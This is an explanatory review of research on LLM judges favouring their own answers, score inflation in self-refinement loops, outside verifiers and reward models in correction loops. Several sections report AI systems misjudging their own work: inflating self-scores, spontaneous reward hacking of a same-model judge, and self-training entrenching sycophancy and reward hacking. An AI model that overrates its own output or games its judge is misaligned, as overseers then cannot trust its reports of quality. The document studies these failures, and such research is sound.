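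In the other 160 of those 278 cases, GPT-4 chose its own reply although people thought it was worse. The rate of such choices, here 57.6%, is the harmful self-preference:

harmful self-preference = P(judge chooses its own answer | its own answer is worse)

This measure leaves out every case in which the model was right to choose itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, call it illegitimate self-preference and show how it relates to the overall excess. Let a be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, h the harmful self-preference, and m the rate at which the judge rejects its own answer when it is the better one. The judge chooses itself too often by

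(1 − a)h − am.

For GPT-4, a is 0.876, h is 0.576 and m is 0.055, which gives 0.071 − 0.048, or about 0.023, the same 2.3 points as before. A model that rarely writes the worse answer can therefore have high harmful self-preference but a small overall excess.

A high rate of harmful self-preference doesn't prove bias either. A judge that can't tell which reply is better may reasonably pick the one that resembles the usual winner. Since GPT-4's replies usually won, this habit would make GPT-4 choose its own replies in most of the cases where they lost. A judge that votes at random would have a harmful self-preference of 50% without favouring anyone. When a model gets a question wrong, it may also be unable to recognise the right answer for the same reason it couldn't produce it.

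### Replacing one wrong answer with another

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control that separates bias from this kind of inability. It works as follows:

1. Find the questions on which the judge's answer is worse than a reference model's answer. An answer key or test suite decides this where one exists, and other models decide it for open-ended tasks.
2. Show the judge its own answer next to the reference answer, in both orders, and record the probability that it votes for its own.
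3. Find another model whose answer to the same question also lost to the reference answer.
4. Put this answer in place of the judge's own and record the probability that the judge votes for it.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the result over all the questions.

Both comparisons use the same questions and reference answers, so the judge's difficulty with them should affect both equally. The difference between the results shows how much more often the judge accepts a losing answer when it wrote that answer itself.

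QuALITY is a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on long passages. On questions that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B got wrong, it voted for its own answer 30.0% of the time. It voted for other models' wrong answers slightly more often, 36.5% of the time, so the difference from step 5 is −6.5 points. Without this control, the 30.0% would look like substantial self-preference.

Google's Gemma-2-9B gave the opposite result on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. It voted for its own losing answers 43.5% of the time and for other models' losing answers 20.6% of the time, a difference of 22.9 points. More than half of its harmful self-preference remained after the control.

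The paper's abstract and introduction describe its headline figure of 89.6% differently. It is the share of measured self-preference covered by the findings that remain statistically significant, according to the abstract, but the share accounted for by the judge's uncertainty, according to the introduction. The results support the introduction, since the control reduces harmful self-preference by an average of 89.55% over the 50 results outside news summarisation that Roytburg and colleagues report for each judge on each task.

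This average weights a result based on 20 losing answers the same as one based on more than 2,000, and reductions of over 100%, as in the Qwen2.5-7B case, push it up. The underlying rates are easier to interpret. Over those 50 results, judges voted for their own losing answers 38.8% of the time on average and for other models' losing answers about 34%, leaving an excess of 4.8 points. Counting news summarisation, the excess is still statistically significant in 28 of the 54 results, so the control doesn't eliminate self-preference.

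For self-correction, the judge's 34% rate of wrong votes on other models' answers matters more than the 4.8-point increase on its own. An equally able outside judge that treated these answers as the original judge treats other models' answers would reduce the rate of wrong votes only from about 39% to 34%. Most of the possible gain would have to come from a judge that is better at recognising errors.

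On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, the apparent bias reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for other models' losing summaries about 18 to 23 points more often than for their own. This evidence is limited because GPT-5 decided which summaries had lost, and the replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, whose losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's.

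### Larger judges

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common assumption that larger and more capable models make more objective judges. Results on AlpacaEval seem to support this, because harmful self-preference falls steadily as the Qwen2.5 models get larger. The table gives results from Roytburg and colleagues in percent, all with Llama-3.1-70B as the reference model.

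| Judge | Votes for its own losing answer | Votes for another model's losing answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7 | 49.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4 | 43.7 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8 | 32.5 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9 | 15.7 | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3 | 10.4 | +11.9 |

The larger judges make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but the improvement is greater on other models' answers than on their own. Qwen2.5-32B is more than twice as likely to accept a losing answer when it wrote the answer itself. The two smallest models show almost no difference because they barely distinguish good answers from bad ones. So a larger judge can be both more accurate and more biased. In a correction loop, Qwen2.5-32B would still be a better judge of its own work than the unbiased Qwen2.5-0.5B.

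However, part of this trend could come from the choice of replacement answers. A strong model's losing answer may be nearly as good as the reference, while a weaker model's is plainly bad, so a fair judge would vote for the strong model's answer more often. Roytburg and colleagues tested for this on the maths, coding and multiple-choice tasks by taking replacement answers only from the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. The difference for Qwen2.5-32B fell from 11.6 points to 3.9, no more than its standard error. For Qwen2.5-72B it fell from 12.8 to 7.9, about twice its standard error. They consider the two methods consistent, but the closer match removes a good part of the bias for the larger models. They did not report the same check for AlpacaEval.

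### Answers of equal quality

Another way to control for quality is to compare only equally good answers. Yang and colleagues collected 20 models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score them from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones from the other models. A choice counted only if the judge made it whichever answer came first.

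Each judge's bias was measured as how often it chose its own answer, minus a baseline of how often it consistently chose a given answer when comparing two answers by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, an excess of 30.7 points. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, so it disfavoured itself by 22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed no significant bias. The average bias over the 20 models was only about 1.7 points.

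Here too, a near-zero result can reflect inconsistency rather than fairness. Llama-3.2-3B had almost no measured bias, but its choices almost always changed when the order of the answers changed. It consistently chose its own answer in only 0.7% of pairs, the same as its baseline.

Yang and colleagues' baseline fails to remove a judge's general preferences for style and length, which is its intended purpose. It counts each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so when a judge consistently chooses one answer, that choice counts once for that answer and once against the other. The baseline therefore can't exceed 50% whatever style the judge prefers, and it mainly measures how consistent the judge is. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would appear to favour its own answers. The matched-answer control has a similar weakness, since the replacement answer can differ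 from the judge's own in style. Both methods can show that a judge favours its own answers more than their quality warrants, but not that it does so because it wrote them.

### What a label changes

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removes writing style from the comparison by taking all the wording from a shared list. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same 200 one-sentence descriptions. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. The models' choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

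Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score when they had no information about the source. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. The advantage averaged 0.18 points across all ten judges, both before and after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. It fell to about zero only when they also left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The effect still varied considerably from judge to judge, so the average of about zero could combine biases for and against the judges' own selections, like those Yang and colleagues found.

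The researchers then paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally and told the judge that each one was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Each selection appeared under both labels, so half the labels were false. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, while the true source made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. For Claude Opus 4.7 the effect came from higher scores for work labelled as its own, and for GPT-5.5 it came from lower scores for work labelled as another model's.

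In a second test, on research proposals scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points. It raised novelty scores but lowered feasibility scores. Panickssery and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2024 by swapping the labels on pairs of summaries. On XSUM, GPT-4 preferred its own summary 73% of the time with correct labels and 32% with the labels reversed. On CNN/DailyMail, the swap only reduced its preference from 94% to 89%, and Llama 2's preferences hardly changed on either dataset.

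*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* treats its results as evidence against the predictability explanation, because a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it and yet received no advantage. This is a weak test, since the explanation concerns how predictable a text's wording is, and every selection used sentences from the same list. Predictability can't explain why the same selection gets a different score under a different label, but a judge could be biased by both labels and predictability.

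Labels matter for self-correction because a prompt that asks a model to review "your answer" labels the answer as the model's own. Self-refinement loops often use such prompts, and Xu and colleagues (2024) found that self-preference grows in these loops. A reward model avoids this bias as long as nothing in its input identifies the author.

### Attempts to reduce the bias

The simplest remedy is to remove the authorship label by having the same model review the answer in a fresh session that contains only the question and the answer. This should prevent the shift in scores that the labels caused. It also takes the answer out of the model's own reply, where Tsui found that models are less likely to correct an error. But the reviewer still has the same knowledge, and the same text is still predictable to it. The matched-answer results suggest that its inability to recognise errors would remain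 the larger problem.

Mahbub and Feng tested whether disguising answers, by replacing words with synonyms or by paraphrasing, would reduce self-preference on QuALITY. If judges prefer their own text because they recognize it, any rewriting that hides the author should help. If they prefer it because it is predictable to them, the rewriting must also make it less predictable, and a paraphrase by the judge's own model could make it more so. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same set-up, two of the three judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, had no excess preference for their own wrong answers. If a disguise makes these two judges vote for their own wrong answers less often, the cause must be something other than reduced self-preference, perhaps that the answers have become less convincing. *Beyond the Surface* also examines response style and the data used in the judge's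 later training as ways to reduce the bias.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before voting has had mixed results. Roytburg and colleagues found that it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's excess preference on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 10.3 points to −4.8. On MATH problems the excess rose from 9.4 points to 18.9, although the 9.4 figure is based on only 29 wrong answers. Yang and colleagues had more success with a structured comparison. The judge picks the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer picked on most of the five wins. They report that this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average among strongly biased models.

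Using several judges might also help, because the same text is unlikely to be equally predictable to all of them. Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge's score less weight when the text has low perplexity for that judge. This requires only the probabilities that a model assigns to the words, so developers could in principle do the same for reward models by using their base models. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends judging with a model family that none of the tested systems use, but warns that the bias may persist because different families are trained on overlapping text.

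## What outside feedback changes when answers are revised repeatedly

A judge that slightly overrates its own text does limited damage in a single comparison. But a correction loop uses its judge repeatedly and keeps the version that scores best, so it tends to keep versions the judge overrates. This happens with any fallible judge, even one with no self-preference, so selection alone can make scores rise faster than quality.

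### How selection magnifies a judge's errors

We can write an answer's score as s = q + e, where q is its true quality and e is the judge's error. We assume that q and e are jointly normal with mean zero, and that the loop keeps the best-scoring of k independent answers. Below, sd is standard deviation, var is variance, and cov is covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together.

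1. The best of the k scores is m(k) · sd(s) on average, where m(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four draws and 2.07 for 32.
2. Answers with a score of s have an average true quality of s · cov(q, s) / var(s).
3. Putting the best score into this expression gives the average quality of the winning answer. The same steps with e in place of q give its average error.

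Since the average answer has a quality and an error of zero, the results are

expected gain in quality = m(k) · cov(q, s) / sd(s)

expected score inflation = m(k) · cov(e, s) / sd(s)

In this comparison, two judges each choose the best of four answers. Answer quality has a standard deviation of 1 and both judges' errors have a standard deviation of 2, but only the first judge's errors are related to quality.

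| | Errors correlate with quality at −0.5 | Errors are independent of quality |
|---|---|---|
| cov(q, e) | −1 | 0 |
| var(s) | 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| cov(q, s) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| cov(e, s) | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 |
| Gain in quality | 0 | 0.46 |
| Score inflation | 1.78 | 1.84 |

The first judge overrates bad answers and underrates good ones by just enough to make its scores unrelated to quality. A model that can't recognize its own mistakes could come close to this when judging its own work, because it would score its wrong answers as highly as its right ones. The second judge's errors are just as large, but using it still produces almost half of the 1.03 gain that a perfect judge would.

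The independent judge helps, but its scores inflate slightly more than those of the judge that doesn't help. So score inflation doesn't show that a judge prefers its own text, or even that the revision loop is failing. Testing whether a judge helps requires a separate measure of answer quality.

Real revision loops may not meet these assumptions. Each revision starts from the previous version, so the candidates aren't independent. If the errors aren't normally distributed, heavy selection can even lower true quality, which is known as over-optimisation.

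### Ten rounds of self-refinement

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied a model judging its own revisions for up to ten rounds. In each round the model listed the faults in its current answer, wrote a new version and scored it. The new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher, so the model's own scores determined which answer was kept, as in the calculation above.

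The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeekMoE 16B. The main task was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, with 100 sentences per language. The study used languages with less training data because GPT-4 already translates the major ones almost as well as people do, which leaves little to correct. The other two tasks were Self-Refine's concept-inclusion task and MATH, with 100 examples each.

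Their measure of bias is the average difference between the model's score and the true quality:

Bias = (1/n) Σ (E[θ̂ᵢ] − θᵢ)

Here θ̂ᵢ is the model's score for its i-th answer, E[θ̂ᵢ] is the expected value of that score, and θᵢ is the answer's true quality. The paper calls the result "self-bias", but it measures only score inflation because it includes no comparison with other models' answers. A second statistic, distance skewness, measures how lopsided the errors are on a scale from 0 to 1.

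Translations started at 0 and lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, down to a minimum of −25. The researchers mostly measured true quality with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference translation, and converted its scores to the same scale. As a check, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models, before the first round and after the tenth.

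| Model | Human score, before → after | Model's own score, before → after | Published bias, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 |

After ten rounds, GPT-4 rated its translations as nearly perfect, while the human score had not changed. GPT-3.5 had rated its first drafts almost as highly, so its bias had little room to grow. (Gemini's published starting bias is 9.62, but its scores give 8.4.) BLEURT showed the same pattern for GPT-4 and Gemini across the four languages.

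One Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's draft translation described four rats without diabetes "that have developed diabetes", and both the human and GPT-4 scored it −11. Two revisions later, the translation was "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes", with the same contradiction and the wrong animal. The human scored it −11 again, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

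The revisions did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, as measured by UniEval, another automatic metric. This may partly explain why the scores rose, since a judge that is weak in Yoruba can rate a translation highly because it reads smoothly.

Results were better on the concept task, where GPT-3.5 started with about 2% of its texts covering every concept and reached about 20% by the fifth round, then stopped improving. Its estimate of its own coverage rose much faster. GPT-4 started at about 40% and overrated itself more in the early rounds, because it had trouble spotting the few concepts still missing. On MATH, bias grew for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

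Bias seemed to build up less in larger models. On Yoruba translation, LLaMA2-70B's bias levelled off after the fifth round of revision, while the bias of the 7B and 13B versions kept growing.

### What the growing bias shows

Xu and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that models favour their own text. The flat human scores are good evidence that the loop did not improve the translations, but the growing bias has other possible explanations.

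Part of their evidence is that bias rises with the number of samples. Three open models each wrote between 1 and 32 translations of every Yoruba sentence and kept the one they scored highest. LLaMA2-7B's bias rose from 8.75 with one sample to 20.9 with 32, Mixtral's from 12.4 to 18.5, and DeepSeekMoE's from 14.8 to 18.5. Under the selection formula, any judge that makes random errors would show such a rise. Going from 4 samples to 32 would double both the independent judge's inflation, from 1.84 to 3.70, and its gain in quality.

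The results on MATH also suggest that the bias doesn't come from a model preferring its own style. In one version of that experiment, a majority vote over ten new solutions replaced the model's verdict on its answer. The bias still grew, even though no judge read the text. The model kept reaching the same wrong answers, so the vote marked them as correct.

The paraphrase test comes closest to measuring self-preference. A separate translation system, Madlad400-10b, translated 100 Yoruba sentences, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini each reworded the translations in its own style without trying to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals, but after the rewording, the bias of all three models increased.

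However, Xu and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to a fall in quality that the models scored as an improvement. A judge that misses new errors would show some of the same increase. BLEURT may also have exaggerated the fall, because rewording can move a translation away from the reference without making it worse. Having each model also score the other models' paraphrases would have helped to separate these explanations, as the matched-answer control did for single comparisons.

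Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, test more directly whether authorship is responsible. They note that Xu and colleagues relied largely on automatic metrics and had only one human annotator. In their study, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 revised each of 23 college application essays five times, with feedback from another instance of the same model. Three human annotators scored every version from 1 to 10, using the same written criteria as the model.

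With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the final round. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 score each essay separately, without the conversation that had produced it. These scores stayed close to the human ones. If GPT-3.5 had been overrating the essays because they were in its own style, it should have done so here too, since the text was the same.

Shared context seems to have mattered more. The judge and the writer each saw either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ones, but when they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge and a writer with the same context misread the criteria in the same way. GPT-4's scores were less inflated, and human ratings of its later essays rose. For GPT-3.5, humans and the judge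 agreed on steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation, similar to the improved fluency of the translations.

The separate scores don't prove that a fresh session would stay accurate inside a loop, because they never influenced the revisions, so the essays couldn't adapt to that judge's errors. The runs with unequal histories are better evidence because those judges did guide the revisions. These runs suggest that the same model with a different context may provide some of the benefit people expect from a different model.

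### When the outside judge has seen the answer

Xu and colleagues also tested outside feedback on the Yoruba task, with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini revising for five rounds. The feedback came from InstructScore, a model that marks the location, type and severity of each error in a translation. All three models showed less bias than with self-feedback, and quality as measured by BLEURT improved steadily.

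The sentence about the mice shows the difference. GPT-4 started from the same draft, which the human had scored −11. After one round of feedback from InstructScore, it wrote "four mice without diabetes that were diabetic", which scored −2. After a second round, it got the mice's age right and scored −1.

InstructScore had access to the reference translation, so this result is weaker support for an external judge than it appears. The experiment changed both the judge and the information available to it. Separating the two effects would take four conditions, with each judge tested with and without the reference, and the study covers only two.

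| | Judge doesn't see the reference | Judge sees the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Generator judges itself | Bias grows, quality doesn't improve | No test |
| Another model judges | No test | Less bias, quality improves |

The improvement could come entirely from the reference, which InstructScore had when judging the drafts and GPT-4 did not. With the reference, GPT-4 might have found the same errors in its own drafts. Without it, InstructScore would have needed to understand Yoruba well enough to spot them.

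Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this is oracle feedback, but point out that InstructScore didn't provide the corrections, so the generator still had to work them out from its own knowledge. However, the position of an error can reveal a lot about the correction. If the judge marks "four" in "four mice" as a serious mistranslation, the number probably doesn't count the mice, which makes "four months old" much easier to find.

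Some of the measured improvement could come from wording that is closer to a reference translation but no more accurate, because BLEURT scores a translation by its similarity to a reference and InstructScore's feedback also pushes the translation towards one. The human ratings of 50 translations per model don't test this, because they cover only the self-feedback runs.

The experiment shows that these models can make good use of accurate feedback, which fits Kamoi and colleagues' conclusion that producing the feedback is the bottleneck. It is much weaker evidence about reward models, which usually see only the prompt and the answer. They belong in the lower left cell of the table, as do correction methods that use them without reference answers.

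### Outside judges with no reference

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that had no such advantage. The study used 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 lines, on nine sets of problems that included mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. A judge saw only the problem and a proposed answer, reasoned step by step, and declared the answer correct or incorrect. Each judge assessed answers from itself, from other models in its family and from models in other families.

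Their measure of a judge's usefulness assumes that the generator keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct. If a judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, it accepts 54 correct and 12 wrong answers out of every 100. About 82% of the accepted answers are then correct, a gain of 22 points. If the judge accepted 60% of the wrong answers, the gain would fall to 9 points. This calculation assumes unlimited attempts, but it also predicted the results of real runs with up to ten attempts.

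The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, somewhat larger when they judged answers from other models in their family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. This tendency decreased slightly when they judged answers from other families.

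Similarity between the judge's and the generator's solutions seems to explain some of this. Lu and colleagues measured how alike 12 models' solutions were by comparing numerical representations of them. The more a judge's solutions resembled the generator's, the more of the generator's wrong answers it accepted, even when the two models came from different families. For pairs from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. This suggests a judge from another developer will help less if its solutions look much like the generator's.

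Some of the trend among stronger models may arise because stronger generators have less room to improve. A generator that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from any judge, while one that is right 40% of the time can gain up to 60. When a strong model judges itself, the generator is also strong, but most of the models in other families are weaker. A strong model's wrong answers may also be more convincing. The comparison averages over groups of generators, so it doesn't show how much a particular generator would gain from a different judge.

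The results also support Tie and colleagues' suggestion that a second check adds little for reasoning models because they already check their own work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Gains were larger on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where checking an answer requires roughly the same knowledge as producing it. An outside judge would have the same difficulty checking a Yoruba sentence without the reference.

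These results make it more plausible that an outside judge can help without seeing the correct answer. However, the judges were prompted language models that accepted or rejected finished answers, and the generators made new attempts instead of revising answers in response to feedback. The experiment therefore tests the decision about which answer to keep, but not how feedback affects revision.

### Training on the model's own scores

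In a correction loop, the judge's errors affect only the answer being revised. If developers use the judge's scores to train the model, the errors change the model's weights and so affect its later answers. If the model is also the judge, the next round of training starts with a judge that was trained on its own errors.

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied this process in reinforcement learning on maths problems. In a common version of this training, the model answers each problem several times and the most frequent answer is rewarded. Suppose 10 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and 3 give the right one. Training rewards the 10 wrong attempts but not the 3 right ones, so 13 of the 16 rewards are wrong. This makes the wrong answer more common, and if it later appears 14 times and the right answer once, 15 rewards are wrong.

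Three measurements describe this failure. Reward noise is the average of |r − r\*|, where r is the reward used in training and r\* is the reward an answer key would have given. Coupling is 1 minus the average of |r − r̃|, where r̃ is the reward the model would have given if it alone had judged its attempts, so coupling is 1 when the model is the only judge. The third measures whether the errors lean towards rewarding wrong answers or withholding rewards from right ones.

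One experiment compared two kinds of reward error, rewarding wrong answers and failing to reward right ones, by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with correct rewards that were deliberately corrupted. For the same total amount of noise, the model ended up less accurate when more of the errors were rewards for wrong answers. These rewards train the model towards wrong answers, while missing rewards only weaken its training towards right ones.

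The type of error a judge makes also matters when choosing one for correction. Accepting wrong answers harms training more than rejecting right ones, and Lu and colleagues found that strong models accept too many wrong answers when judging their own work.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems and tested it on six sets of maths problems. The table gives the average accuracy over eight attempts and the share of problems the model solved at least once in those eight.

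| Source of the reward | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in eight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Model judges its own answers | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Share of attempts with the same answer | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Most frequent answer | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| Two-model ensemble (RLER) | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Answer key | 38.9 | 55.5 |

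Training the model on its own verdicts nearly halved its accuracy. Rewarding agreement raised average accuracy, but every method without an answer key reduced the share of problems that the model could solve at all. The model became more consistent on problems it could already solve often, but could no longer solve some of the harder ones.

Self-judging may have done poorly because Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model built to solve maths problems, is a bad judge, and not necessarily because of self-preference.

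Tan and colleagues propose RLER, which trains two copies of the model on different problems and bases the rewards on both copies' answers, so that neither copy's confident mistakes determine the rewards alone. It also gives partial rewards when the copies disagree, and merges the copies into one model at the end. The reported improvement over the best earlier method is 2.2 points, or 6.2% in relative terms. Removing the ensemble hurt accuracy more than removing any other component. Because the copies share a base model, this is a very mild form of outside judgement, yet its accuracy came within 1.4 points of training with the answer key.

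Self-scoring can change more than accuracy. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) examined seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, including versions of Self-Refine and self-rewarding. They fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults, then applied each method and measured whether the fault became more or less common.

| Fault | Share of runs in which it became less common |
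|---|---|
| Broadly harmful behaviour learned from narrow bad advice (emergent misalignment) | 72% |
| Exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored (reward hacking) | 63% |
| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | 50% |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer (sycophancy) | 25% |

Sycophancy, measured by how often the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a simple arithmetic problem, usually got worse. Self-refinement increased it by 7.8 percentage points on average and self-rewarding by 6.0. Africa and Mani suggest that agreement training reinforces whatever a model does reliably. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of praise and confirmation, while the attempts at reward hacking varied widely.

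There are important exceptions. Sycophancy hardly changed in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, but rose by 19.8 points in the base version. In the two 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking became more common in all ten runs, although the researchers trained each model only once per method.

They also prove a more general version of the selection result that does not assume normal distributions. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. If η never falls as the score rises, then the best-scoring of k answers is at least as likely to show the fault as a random answer, and this likelihood never falls as k grows.

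In most of their experiments, however, η was nearly flat, so choosing by score can't explain most of the changes. Training on a single answer per prompt, without selection, reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking in most runs. It changed the average rate of sycophancy by only −0.7 points, so selection or refinement may be what makes sycophancy worse. The evidence for this is weaker because the single answers also came from a less random sampling method than most of the others.

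In another experiment, an external reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the best of several candidate answers for each training prompt. Sycophancy still increased in 18 of 20 runs, by an average of 1.5 points. The reward model could choose only among answers written by the sycophantic models. Before this step, those models confirmed wrong answers about 78% of the time on average, so many prompts may have had no better candidate.

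## Ways to put a reward model into the loop

A reward model can make one or several of the five decisions in the correction loop, and published designs differ in which ones they assign to it. The table shows who makes each decision in six designs.

| Design | Whether to revise | Where the error is | What to change | Which version to keep | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as gate and selector | Reward model | Generator | Generator | Reward model | After one revision |
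| Restart at the first bad step | Reward model | Process reward model | Generator | Reward model | After one revision |
| Trained critic | Critic | Critic | Critic and generator | Latest version, unless another judge chooses | Critic or round limit |
| Best and worst samples explained | Nobody (it always revises) | Generator | Generator | Reward model | After a fixed number of rounds |
| Outside metrics | Metrics | Generator | Generator | Metrics | Metrics or round limit |
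| Reward model only in training | Generator | Generator | Generator | Generator | Generator |

The generator writes the revision in every design. It also has to find the error, unless a process reward model or a critic points it out.

### A score as gate and selector

In the simplest design, the reward model receives the problem and the draft and returns a score. If the score is below a threshold, the generator revises the draft, and the reward model then picks the better version. This requires at most two calls to the generator.

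Shridhar and colleagues used two small trained judges, the Asker and the Truster, for these decisions. To train the Asker, they had the generator answer each training problem five times and used the answer key to label which answers needed revision. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. In the self-judging column, the generator decides for itself what to revise, also using sub-questions.

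| Generator | Draft | Generator judges itself | 13B Asker decides | Truster then picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 70B | 59.7 | 59.8 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| LLaMA 70B Chat | 58.9 | 58.8 | 63.0 | 63.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 71.3 | 72.3 | 78.5 | 79.9 |
| ChatGPT | 77.7 | 78.5 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4 | 91.9 | – | 93.7 | 94.1 |

Most of the gain came from the Asker. The Truster, which chooses between the draft and the revision, added only 0.3 to 1.4 points, partly because the two had the same final answer in 80% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT's 82.2% is similar to what a majority vote over three answers achieves. The loop may use less compute than the vote, since it calls ChatGPT at most twice, but it isn't clearly more accurate.

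On StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, self-judging lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 73.6% to 70.5%, while the 13B Asker raised it to 75.8%. The generator also received correct background facts from the dataset when it revised, so the improvement over the draft isn't due to the judge alone.

These experiments can't show whether the outside judge helped by avoiding self-preference. The Asker was a separate model, but it had also been trained on thousands of labelled solutions, while the self-judging generator had only a prompt. That training may have mattered more than the separation. With LLaMA 70B as the generator, Askers of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters reached 61.3%, 62.7% and 63.6%. The best Asker was a fine-tuned model of the same size and model family as the generator.

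### Restarting at the first bad step

An outcome reward model can score a solution after each step. Havrilla and colleagues found that it flags too many valid steps as wrong, because its score reflects how likely the generator is to finish correctly.

Their stepwise reward model uses a different label. From each step of a sampled solution, the generator tries to finish the problem eight times, and the step counts as good if any attempt reaches the right answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a positive label is

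1 − (1 − p)⁸.

If a model reaches the right answer in 30% of its attempts from a correct step on a hard problem, an ideal outcome reward model scores that step 0.3, so a cutoff of 0.5 would mark it as an error. The stepwise label, which is positive if any of eight attempts from the step reaches the right answer, would be positive 94% of the time. This method also mislabels some wrong steps. If one attempt in 20 from a wrong step still reaches the right answer, the step gets a positive label 34% of the time. The method needs no human labels, but it does need eight extra attempts for every step in the training data.

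The following example uses invented scores to compare the two designs. A 240-litre tank is a quarter full. A pump adds 12 litres a minute and a leak drains 4. How long does the tank take to fill?

| Step | Draft | Step score (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tank already holds 240 ÷ 4 = 60 litres. | 0.97 |
| 2 | It needs 240 − 60 = 180 more litres. | 0.95 |
| 3 | The water rises by 12 + 4 = 16 litres a minute. | 0.08 |
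| 4 | Filling takes 180 ÷ 16 = 11.25 minutes. | 0.05 |

If the loop uses a single score to decide whether to revise, the draft's score of 0.12 falls below the cutoff of 0.5. This score indicates that something is probably wrong but not where, so the generator rewrites the whole solution. Suppose the new version subtracts the leak but leaves out the water already in the tank, giving 240 ÷ 8 = 30 minutes. If the reward model scores this version 0.31, the loop keeps it over the draft, although both are wrong.

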